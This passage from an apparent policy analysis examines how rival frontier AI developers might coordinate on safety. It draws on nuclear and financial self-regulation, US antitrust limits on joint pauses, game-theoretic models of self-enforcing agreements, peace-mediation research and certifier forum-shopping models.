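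Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the NRC, attributes INPO's power mainly to insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators in effect insure one another, so each has money at stake in the others' safety. Joining INPO is voluntary, but Devanney believes a plant outside it would find insurance almost impossible to get. This part of INPO's power therefore depends on a statute, even though INPO needed no legislation of its own.

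The NRC backs INPO with the kind of threat that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They draw on Joseph Rees's detailed 1994 study of INPO, in which he called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that INPO had far fewer companies to deal with than the chemical association, and that regulation had reduced competition among utilities. A careful utility therefore had little reason to worry about losing customers to a careless one, which is the main worry of a careful AI developer.

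The US accident record is limited evidence that INPO made nuclear plants safer. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, and the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since 1979, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. But universal membership leaves no comparison group, and accidents are rare anyway. If the US would have had one serious accident every 20 years on average without INPO, there would still be about a one in ten chance of having none in 47 years.

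Even if safety did improve, the NRC and the operators deserve some of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of it to the utilities' own teams and mentions several other industry bodies that helped. Many of the people who explain INPO's success have also worked for it, so their accounts may favor it. The case for INPO therefore rests mostly on how sensible its design looks and on Rees's close study of one industry. This is weaker evidence than the numbers against Responsible Care, although those also come from a single industry.

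Outsiders who wanted to copy INPO saw it as an addition to state regulation, not a replacement for it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the disaster, said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil drilling in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

INPO may be losing influence over the nuclear industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups are balking at joining. INPO developed among established utilities that expected to deal with one another for decades, whereas new companies enter AI all the time, and some have little reputation to lose.

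### FINRA: a self-regulator that companies must join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA is an association registered with the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to such an association.

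FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and expulsion generally puts a firm out of the brokerage business. A firm that thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it can take action against FINRA for failing to enforce them. Brokers can't escape the rules by declining to join, so the free-rider problem largely disappears.

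Compulsory membership doesn't guarantee strict rules. FINRA's board must have more public than industry members, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that the public members' own conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Industry funding is another concern. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the crisis badly damaged trust in those ratings.

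The July 2026 article responded to Demis Hassabis, who had just proposed a frontier AI body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required to sell in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Until then, the body would have much the same weakness as Responsible Care, except that companies expecting participation to become mandatory would have a reason to join early and influence the rules.

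An AI body could copy a good deal from the three models without waiting for a law:

| Feature | Model | Possible without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on loan from other companies | INPO | Yes, if members sign contracts that guarantee access to unreleased models |
| Confidential grades for chief executives | INPO | Yes |
| Certification by outside auditors | Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes |
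| A board with a public majority | FINRA | Yes |
| A link to insurance | INPO | Partly. Insurers could ask for membership, but AI developers don't insure one another |
| Passing bad results to a regulator | INPO | Partly. Members can agree to it, but a regulator must have power to act |
| Fines and expulsion | FINRA | Partly. Members can accept them by contract, but can also resign, and competition law limits joint penalties |
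| Compulsory membership | FINRA | No |
| Binding official review of rules and penalties | FINRA | No |

The contracts in the first row would be a real change, because companies now give testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The article also recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that neutral sources fund the writing of standards. A willing donor could provide this funding, which also requires no statute.

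### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

The most valuable promise in the two-company games was to hold a model back while the rival did the same. It is also the most likely to break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example.

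Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could well see a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies set it up:

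- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the companies formally promise one another to pause, they risk per se illegality.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, they are in a better position. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

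A go-between therefore doesn't solve the legal problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pause needs commitment, verification and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff needs the same three things to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more generous to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, class actions and triple damages.

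Such a case began on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say that this amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever the outcome, the suit shows that announcing promises on the same day, which reassures rivals, can also create evidence against the companies.

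Less ambitious cooperation is safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also considers joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, none of which requires keeping a product off the market. Felstead noted in Lawfare in March 2026 that the risk still grows if companies show each other unreleased models or private safety research.

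### What a government invitation protects

Companies may lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition, and the subscribers who sued don't dispute this. They may also obey a law together. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, complying with it would plainly not be a conspiracy.

An official's invitation or approval gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant it. So if the White House invited six developers to agree on a joint delay, its invitation alone wouldn't protect them, and a king's invitation would offer even less protection. The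 accord's promise to hire auditors carries less antitrust risk because it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Standards bodies have some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the authorities of its work is also liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it needs an open process with a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The protection doesn't extend to price-fixing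 or dividing up markets, and the 2004 extension covers the standards body but not the companies that take part. An AI standards authority could therefore write a method for testing models with fairly little legal risk, but its members would take a bigger risk if they used the authority to agree on when to release models.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an answer often takes months, which is too slow for a newly discovered danger. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*). The Mercatus Center urged them to state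 explicitly that genuine joint ventures in AI research and testing are presumed to help competition.

The uncertainty already affects what companies discuss. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Lawyers disagree about how much of this caution is necessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

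### The argument over an exemption

Few people outside the industry want to give AI companies a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the competition experts consulted in November rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

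The agencies' political leaders are suspicious too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors.

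A narrower exemption has had some support in both parties. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to put one into the annual defence bill in 2026. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two members of the House. The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies assured companies that competition law shouldn't stop them from sharing information about attacks, but companies remained nervous about private lawsuits and state law, and Congress gave them statutory protection the next year.

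The bill would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of the ability to switch off an AI system. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely for that purpose. Before a coordinated delay, it would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop conduct that broke competition law. Just Security's article argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its authors helped develop the proposal. The safeguards it describes are meant to prevent collusion, and none would penalise a company that promised its rivals to wait and then released its model anyway.

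## One agreement or several

The law does little to help AI developers hold one another to a promise to wait, so such a promise usually has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each company is better off staying in the agreement than leaving it, given how the others would react. Most of the theory comes from economists who study environmental treaties, which also have to be self-enforcing because no court can make a country cut its emissions. In some of their models, several small agreements together attract more members than a single large one.

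### Why large agreements shrink

According to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), treaties that nobody can enforce achieve little when many countries share a resource. In an example of this difficulty with invented numbers, ten identical AI developers can each take a precaution. It costs the developer that takes it 1 and gives all ten a benefit of 0.4 each, perhaps because fewer accidents mean more public trust in AI.

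The ten companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that took the precaution alone would pay 1 and get 0.4, so without an agreement none of them takes it. If all ten took it, each would pay 1 and get 4, a net gain of 3.

Now suppose some of the companies sign an agreement and then do whatever is best for the signatories as a group. In a group of three, each precaution is worth 1.2 to the group, which is more than a company loses by taking it, so all three take precautions and end up with 0.2 each. In a group of two, each precaution is worth only 0.8, so neither company takes one. If one of the three leaves, the other two will stop taking precautions and the leaver will get 0 instead of 0.2, so all three stay.

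A group of six would be better for everyone, but it doesn't last, because each member gets 1.4 by staying and 2.0 by being the only one to leave. The other five still gain by carrying on, so the leaver benefits from their precautions without taking any itself. The remaining members can reason in the same way until only three are left. No outsider wants to join those three, because an outsider gets 1.2 and a fourth member would get 0.6.

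In this kind of model, the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 2.5, so three companies stay in. Fewer companies stay in when the precaution is more valuable. If the benefit were 0.9, only two would stay, although each of the ten would gain 8 if they all cooperated. If it were 0.12, nine would stay, but even full cooperation would be worth only 0.2 to each company. Wide participation may therefore be a sign that the companies had little to gain from cooperating.

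### How a second agreement can help

Suppose a second convener now gathers three of the seven companies that stayed outside, and the two groups decide separately what to do:

| Agreements | Companies taking care | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of three | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |
| One group of six | 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | No |
| Two groups of three | 6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
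| Three groups of three | 9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Yes |

Two agreements hold six companies, while a single agreement holds only three. With two groups of three, a company that leaves still benefits from the other group's precautions, but its own group collapses, so its payoff falls from 1.4 to 1.2. Switching groups would also leave it worse off, because its old group would stop and it would get 0.6 as the fourth member of the new one. Hagen and Eisenack (2014), in *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries*, call such outcomes "linchpin" equilibria, because each agreement depends on every one of its members. A single group of six doesn't hold together this way, because the others would continue their precautions if one company left.

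Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* for countries that face the same choice repeatedly. Members can punish a cheater by suspending their own efforts, but the threat works only if they wouldn't rather forgive the cheater and start again. Under that condition, two regional agreements can keep more countries cooperating than a single global treaty can.

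Hagen and Eisenack's model has two types of country, one of which benefits more from emission cuts. Two agreements again produce more cuts than one, as long as each extra cut is worth as much as the one before. Their later paper, *Climate Clubs Versus Single Coalitions* (2019), lets every country differ. It also finds that more countries cooperate when several coalitions are possible, if each tonne of emissions does the same damage.

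### When a second agreement adds little

Precautions often become less valuable as more companies take them. Suppose the first three in the example are each worth 0.4 to every developer, but any further one is worth only 0.1. Even if all seven outsiders signed a second agreement, each precaution would be worth just 0.7 to them as a group, so they would do nothing. Hagen and Eisenack (2014) found the same pattern when they assumed that further emissions cuts bring smaller benefits. One coalition makes the cuts while the other becomes a "pseudo-agreement" that free-rides on them, and total emissions are the same as with a single agreement. However, they cite numerical examples by Osmani and Tol in which a second coalition sometimes reduced the total effort.

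The two groups in the worked example also have no members in common. The founders of the planned standards authority have all signed the White House accord, so the authority doesn't yet include anyone outside the accord. Agreements with overlapping membership can still be useful if they cover different precautions. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends splitting up the climate problem in this way, with separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Similarly, one AI agreement might cover testing and another incident reporting.

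A third reservation is that the standard test assumes a company thinking of leaving looks only at what happens immediately afterwards. If a member of the group of six instead expects its exit to set off others until only three companies remain, it expects to end up with 1.2, not 2.0, and would rather stay for 1.4. By the same logic, a single agreement of nine is also stable, so one convener could hold as many companies as three conveners. In a climate model by Vosooghi and co-authors, countries that look ahead like this also sustain much larger coalitions than the standard test allows.

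But looking ahead can also weaken small groups. With two groups of three, a company that leaves might expect one of the four outsiders to take its place. The outsider would get 1.4 by stepping in and 1.2 if the group collapsed, so it would have a reason to step in, and the company that left would then get 2.4. So how well several agreements work depends on what companies expect their rivals to do after an exit, which modelers have to assume.

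### When everyone is needed

The conclusion about two agreements reverses if safety is all-or-nothing. Suppose the precautions are worth 4 to each developer if all ten take them, and nothing if even one does not. Full cooperation still leaves each company with 3, but a company that drops out falls from 3 to 0, so nobody is tempted to free ride. The remaining problem, as in the stag hunt, is that a company that takes the precautions loses 1 if any of the other nine doesn't.

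Two agreements of five don't solve this. If each agreement binds its members as soon as those five have signed, the first group to start bears the full burden and gains nothing until the other follows. Each group would rather wait for the other, so both may wait indefinitely. Three groups of three did best in the earlier example, but here nine companies would each give up 1 without making anyone safer.

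One convener can fix this with a *minimum participation rule*, under which the agreement binds only once a stated number of companies has joined. If the number is ten, a company that signs is bound only if the other nine sign too. It gets 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. If it refuses, it always gets 0. Signing is therefore never the worse choice, however little the company trusts its rivals. Once all ten are bound, none gains by breaking the agreement.

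Two conveners could do as well as one if their texts shared a threshold, so that neither took effect until ten companies had signed one or the other. The shared threshold is what matters, but a single convener can set it and count the signatures without negotiating with anyone else who wants credit for the result.

If an agreement takes effect only when every company joins, any one company can block it. A company that would get only 0.8 from safety won't contribute 1, and the other nine will lose 3 each. They could compensate it, but then every company would have a reason to understate how much it values safety, the private-information problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described. If the companies promised to hold back products, a threshold clause would also be written evidence of an agreement.

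### Minimum participation rules in practice

According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation rule. Many of these treaties deal with problems where each country's effort helps a little. A threshold of ten would also work in the first example, if the companies believed in it, because a company that left would end the whole agreement and lose 3.

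In that example, though, the threat is hard to believe. If nine companies have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine get 2.6 each if they go ahead anyway and nothing if they stick to the rule. The tenth company can guess that they will go ahead, which would give it 3.6. When safety is all-or-nothing, the threat is credible because nine precautions are worth nothing without the tenth.

Countries nevertheless accept these rules in problems with strong incentives to free ride. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model a negotiation in which countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to sign. In their model, the rule usually sustains a treaty that covers some of the countries. In an earlier version (2003), they add that even countries that don't intend to sign may agree to the rule. In the worked example,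 three companies take care without a rule, and each outsider gets 1.2. With a threshold of six that everyone believes in, six take care and each outsider gets 2.4, so even companies that plan to free ride benefit from voting for the rule.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports experiments in which players chose how many of them had to join for an agreement to take effect. This rule was highly effective when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked groups that would have made a profit, possibly because they thought it unfair that others would benefit without joining. A convener who wants six of ten developers to sign should therefore expect some of the six to resist, even if signing is in their interest. Companies answer to shareholders and may care less about fairness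 than the players did, but some chief executives have also resented rivals who benefited without contributing.

### Which AI risks fit which case

Whether developers need a single agreement or can rely on several depends on how much safety is lost when one company stays out. The everyday harms of AI products, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, are roughly proportional to use. If ten developers had equal numbers of users, each could remove about a tenth of the harm by taking care, whatever the others did. Several agreements with different members can help with these harms, and little safety is lost if one developer doesn't sign.

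Safety-testing research is closer to the case of diminishing benefits. Once a few companies have published a good test for a danger, every developer can use it, so a second group that develops its own version adds less. A second agreement on such research may well become a pseudo-agreement.

Preventing models from helping with biological weapons is closer to all-or-nothing. Someone looking for that help needs only one capable model without safeguards, so nine careful developers don't provide much protection if a tenth releases such a model. A convener also has to know who all ten are, and may leave out developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

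Even this danger is probably not all-or-nothing. The careless developer's model might be weaker than the rest, or the attacker might give up before finding it. Suppose nine precautions out of ten are worth 2 to each company and all ten are worth 4. Nine companies would then go ahead even without the tenth. The tenth would still join, because it would get 2 by staying out and 3 by joining (4 minus the precaution's cost of 1). A single agreement can include every company if the last company's own precaution is worth more to it than the precaution costs.

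A joint delay in releasing more capable models also needs a threshold, but not necessarily one that includes every developer. If six companies are well ahead of the rest, the delay may work once those six have joined. The right number is hard to judge. If the convener sets the threshold at eight when ten are needed, eight companies delay their models without achieving the agreement's purpose. Setting it at ten when eight would be enough lets two companies that weren't needed block the agreement by staying out.

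### More mediators, more or less success

These models count agreements but leave out the time and effort it takes to negotiate them. Having several conveners affects how those negotiations go, and the best evidence again comes from peace mediation. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 had more than one mediator (Menninga 2024, *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*).

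*Herding Cats* (Crocker, Hampson and Aall, 1999) is a collection of case studies by mediators. Its title refers to the trouble a lead mediator has with other mediators, who can leave or start competing initiatives at any time. An extra mediator can open a new channel when talks have stalled or build support for an existing agreement, but can also make it unclear who is in charge and give each side somewhere else to lobby. If AI developers had several conveners, they could similarly choose the easiest one.

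If extra mediators bring both help and trouble, there may be a best number. Böhmelt argues in *Disaggregating Mediations* (2011) that success rises and then falls as a group of mediators grows. In an example with invented numbers, the first mediator could add 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1, because each brings fewer new contacts than the one before. If every pair of mediators that has to coordinate takes away 1 point, the net gain is 10 points with one mediator, 15 with two and 16 with three, but 14 with four, because four mediators form six pairs.

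Böhmelt expects mediators who distrust one another to bring their quarrels into the talks, so three governments on friendly terms could do better than two that are hostile to each other.

*Complementary mediation* (Menninga, 2020) examined 312 mediation efforts in civil wars from 1989 to 2006 and found that, all else being equal, each side was less likely to sign as the number of mediators grew. But a new mediator often brings influence that the others lack. The best results came from combining material power with softer assets, such as good relations with the two sides and a credible commitment to stay involved. Coordination among the mediators removed much of the harm from having more of them.

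In the 2024 paper, Menninga found that an agreement was more likely if the team included a mediator biased towards each side. This fits Kydd's argument that a company will believe bad news from a mediator who shares its interests. Persuading both sides therefore takes two mediators, one biased towards each. The African Union's mediation team for the war between Ethiopia and Tigrayan forces had some of this balance. The Tigrayans suspected the former Nigerian president Olusegun Obasanjo of partiality, so the union formed a panel that also included a former Kenyan president and a former South African deputy president. The panel helped the two sides reach a ceasefire in November 2022.

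The equivalent for AI developers might be pairing a go-between Meta trusts with one Anthropic trusts. However, Menninga found the benefit of balance only in small teams.

Selection bias is a problem here too, so none of these studies can show that changing the number of mediators would change the result. *Multiparty mediation in civil war*, another study by Menninga, found that more mediators step in as battle deaths rise. If the bloodiest wars are also the hardest to settle, having many mediators will look less effective than it is. Coordination could look more effective than it is, because governments coordinate more easily when they already agree about how a war should end, and such wars may be easier to settle anyway.

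### Rivals, partners and successors

The effect of having several conveners depends largely on how they deal with one another. Sudan is an extreme case of rivalry. *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World* (Whitfield, 2025) describes the peace efforts that followed the outbreak of war between two military forces there in April 2023. The United States and Saudi Arabia held ceasefire talks in Jeddah, the African Union published a roadmap, a regional bloc of East African states adopted another, and Egypt gathered Sudan's neighbours. In July 2024, thirty-two governments and organisations met and agreed that they needed to coordinate. That same month, it emerged that the UN and the US were separately planning talks in Geneva at almost the same time.

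In April 2025, an attempt to form a single contact group failed because Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates couldn't agree on the wording of a joint statement. The Emirates had been arming one of the two forces, and Egypt had long supported the other. So there were many mediators partly because their interests conflicted. Merging their efforts would have been difficult and might not have ended the war.

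Coordinated conveners share information and divide up the work. The United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the UN to broker the Lusaka Protocol, a peace agreement for Angola. Whitfield also describes two-level arrangements, such as the contact group for the Central African Republic, where eight members formed a core inside a larger group. A small core can negotiate quickly, while the larger group keeps other interested governments informed. Whitfield warns that running such a group takes a lot of time, and that having no group is sometimes best.

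Conveners could divide the six jobs among themselves. One might invite the companies and draft a text, and another might check compliance. For an all-or-nothing danger, they would also have to agree on a common threshold, because otherwise each group of signatories could still be waiting for the other.

Conveners who act one after another don't send conflicting messages at the same time, and each may be suited to a different stage. Crocker and colleagues suggest that private groups may be the only third parties involved early in a conflict, while governments or international organisations have the influence needed once there is full-scale violence. But later attempts don't necessarily build on earlier ones. Previous studies argued that repeated mediation helps to end a conflict by gradually reducing uncertainty, but the evidence was inconclusive. Böhmelt proposes in *Failing to succeed?*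 (2013) that success follows a curve as the number of past attempts grows, rather than rising steadily.

When one convener succeeds another, there can also be a gap between them. Crocker and colleagues worry about settlements that become "orphaned" because nobody takes responsibility for them after the signing. With AI developers, a new convener could avoid this by taking over the previous one's text, list of signatories and arrangements for checking compliance. A minimum participation rule would also help, because companies that signed early would not have to act on their commitments while a later convener recruited the rest.

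## How companies choose a convener: the economics of forum shopping

If several conveners are available, a company can choose the one it expects to ask the least of it. The others may then relax their own terms to avoid losing companies, lowering standards everywhere. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) shows that this needn't happen. In its model, a company with a weak case chooses a tougher certifier and makes more concessions than a company with a strong case, because the people it wants to convince would give little weight to a friendly certifier's approval.

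### The model in steps

A company wants people to adopt something whose quality they can't fully judge. In the original setting, users are deciding whether to adopt a technical standard. In the case of an AI developer, hospitals might be deciding whether to buy a new model. A convener acts as a certifier if the hospitals can learn something about the developer from the convener's public backing.

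What users gain from adopting is *a* + *b* + *c*:

- *a* is the appeal that everyone can see, such as the developer's reputation. It can be negative.
- *b* is hidden quality, such as how safe the model really is. At first neither the company nor the users know it.
- *c* is the company's concessions. A standard's owner might license its patents for free, and an AI developer might accept months of outside testing.

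Concessions reduce the company's profit. The certifier cares about users but also gives the company's profit a weight, α (alpha), which is higher for friendlier certifiers. It endorses the product if the users' gain plus α times the profit is at least zero. A certifier with an α of 0 cares only about users, and one with an α of 1 counts a gain to the company as much as an equal gain to users.

The game has three stages:

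1. The company picks a certifier and a concession.
2. The certifier learns *b* and decides whether to endorse.
3. The users, who know everything except *b*, decide whether to adopt.

Users learn from an endorsement only that *b* was high enough for this certifier, not its exact value. A tough certifier endorses less often, but users can expect a higher *b* when it does. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found in *Certifying New Technologies* that a standards body is an effective certifier only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

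### Why a weaker case calls for a tougher certifier

Suppose *b* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the company's profit is 1 − *c*². If the certifier endorses whenever *b* is above some bar, users expect *b* to be halfway between the bar and 1. The company wants the lowest bar that will still convince them. With that bar, the chance of endorsement works out at 1 + *a* + *c*, so the company picks the concession that makes (1 + *a* + *c*)(1 − *c*²) as large as possible. The best certifier for it then has an α of 1/(2*c*). Here are the results for two companies, one more appealing than the other:

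| | Stronger case (*a* = −0.6) | Weaker case (*a* = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 0.459 | 0.545 |
| Certifier's α | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Lowest *b* the certifier endorses | −0.72 | −0.29 |
| Chance of endorsement | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Expected profit | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Profit with no certifier | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The company with the weaker case concedes more, chooses a tougher certifier and still has a lower chance of success. If it chose the same certifier and offered the same concession as the other company, users would expect to lose 0.15 from an endorsed product and would refuse it.

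The company could keep the friendlier certifier and raise its concession to 0.60. Or it could hold its concession at 0.459 and find a certifier with an α of 0.71, who would endorse only 56% of the time. Its best choice lies between the two, because each further concession reduces its payoff by more than the last.

The last row of the table shows what a company gets if it convinces users with concessions alone. A certifier adds little to the profit of the company with the stronger case but more than doubles the other company's profit. Any company with an *a* above about −0.41 would do best without a certifier. So in this model, the companies that outsiders already trust benefit least from a convener.

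In both columns, users only break even on average, because each company looks for the friendliest certifier that users will still believe. The weaker product's larger concession and tougher certifier make up for its lack of appeal but don't make it better than the stronger product. Similarly, an AI developer may sign a demanding text under a strict convener because nobody would have believed anything less.

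AI developers often have to share a convener, and these two companies would disagree about how strict it should be. If both used the tougher certifier and the larger concession, the expected profit of the company with the stronger case would fall from 0.68 to 0.56. If both used the friendlier terms, the other company would earn nothing, because users would reject its product. A well-trusted developer may therefore resist a strict convener even if it has nothing to hide.

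### A test on standards bodies

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies, most of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They couldn't observe α directly, so they gave each body one point for each of four features that they took as signs of friendliness to the owners of technology:

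- It was a special interest group, a type of body that often admits only patent holders and also markets the standard.
- All its members were companies.
- It approved standards by simple majority, which is easier to win than a consensus or a supermajority.
- It was founded after 1995. Older bodies had traditions that slowed the spread of rules favouring technology owners.

Each standards body's concession score was based on its rules. A body got one point if it required owners of essential patents to license them on at least "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, another if the licences had to be free, and another if owners had to take disputes to the body's own tribunal.

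The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to demand less, as the model predicts. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Bodies with binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4, compared with 1.6 for those without it. But only about one body in ten had either rule, so these comparisons depend on a handful of organisations.

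The model also predicts that companies with stronger technologies choose friendlier bodies. Chiao and colleagues used a technical field's maturity as a proxy for the appeal of its standards, reasoning that time resolves many doubts. Bodies in mature fields scored 1.7 for friendliness and the others scored 1.1, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

Patent disclosure rules didn't fit the pattern, because friendly and unfriendly bodies were about equally likely to have them. Chiao and colleagues had expected disclosure to differ from other concessions, because it can reveal a company's plans to competitors. Only 5% of the bodies that required disclosure also required free licences, compared with 38% of the other bodies. A user who is sure of a free licence has less to fear from a hidden patent, so one concession can substitute for another. Similarly, an AI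 developer that let an auditor block its releases might not have to publish as much about its tests.

Chiao and colleagues examined the bodies' rules but didn't follow any company as it chose between bodies. They also gave every feature equal weight, which they call an imperfect approximation. The correlation fits the model well, but bodies that care about users might ask for more even without forum shopping.

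### When there are few certifiers

Chiao and colleagues took up that rival explanation by asking what happens when a company has only a few certifiers to choose from. The pattern can then reverse, with friendlier certifiers demanding *larger* concessions. Suppose certifiers compete for the company with the weaker case (*a* = −0.9), and each asks for the concession that would make it most attractive to the company while still convincing users:

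| Certifier | α | Concession | Chance of endorsement | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0.80 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.450 |
| The company's ideal | 0.92 | 0.545 | 64.5% | 0.453 |
| Friendly | 1.20 | 0.63 | 73% | 0.441 |

Users have little faith in the friendly certifier, so it needs a large concession to make its endorsement worth having. They already trust the tough certifier, so it can ask for less, which helps it attract a company that might otherwise find it too risky. In the earlier table, the tougher certifier was paired with the larger concession because a different company was using it, whereas here only the certifier changes.

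The model predicts a weaker link between toughness and concessions where bodies have few competitors. If tough bodies got large concessions because of their market power, the link should be strongest there. The typical body in the sample had about 14 others in its technical field. When Chiao and colleagues split the sample in half by number of competitors, the link was stronger among bodies with more competitors. Three of the four signs of friendliness were statistically significant in that half, and none were in the other. However, the overall friendliness score was significant in both halves, and its effect was only slightly larger where there were more competitors. Each half had fewer than 30 bodies, so the split is weak evidence that competition matters.

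AI developers are probably closer to the case with few certifiers, since few people or organisations can bring their chief executives together. A convener with a reputation for toughness might then be credible with an agreement that demands little, while a trade body would need large concessions from its members to convince anyone. Chiao and colleagues note that a company that dislikes all the existing options can also found its own body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do this, but outsiders who know who founded a body can take into account that it will probably favour its founders.

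### When outsiders can't tell how strict a certifier is

Users in the model know α. If they didn't, they couldn't discount a friendly certifier's endorsement, and the company would have no reason to choose a tough one.

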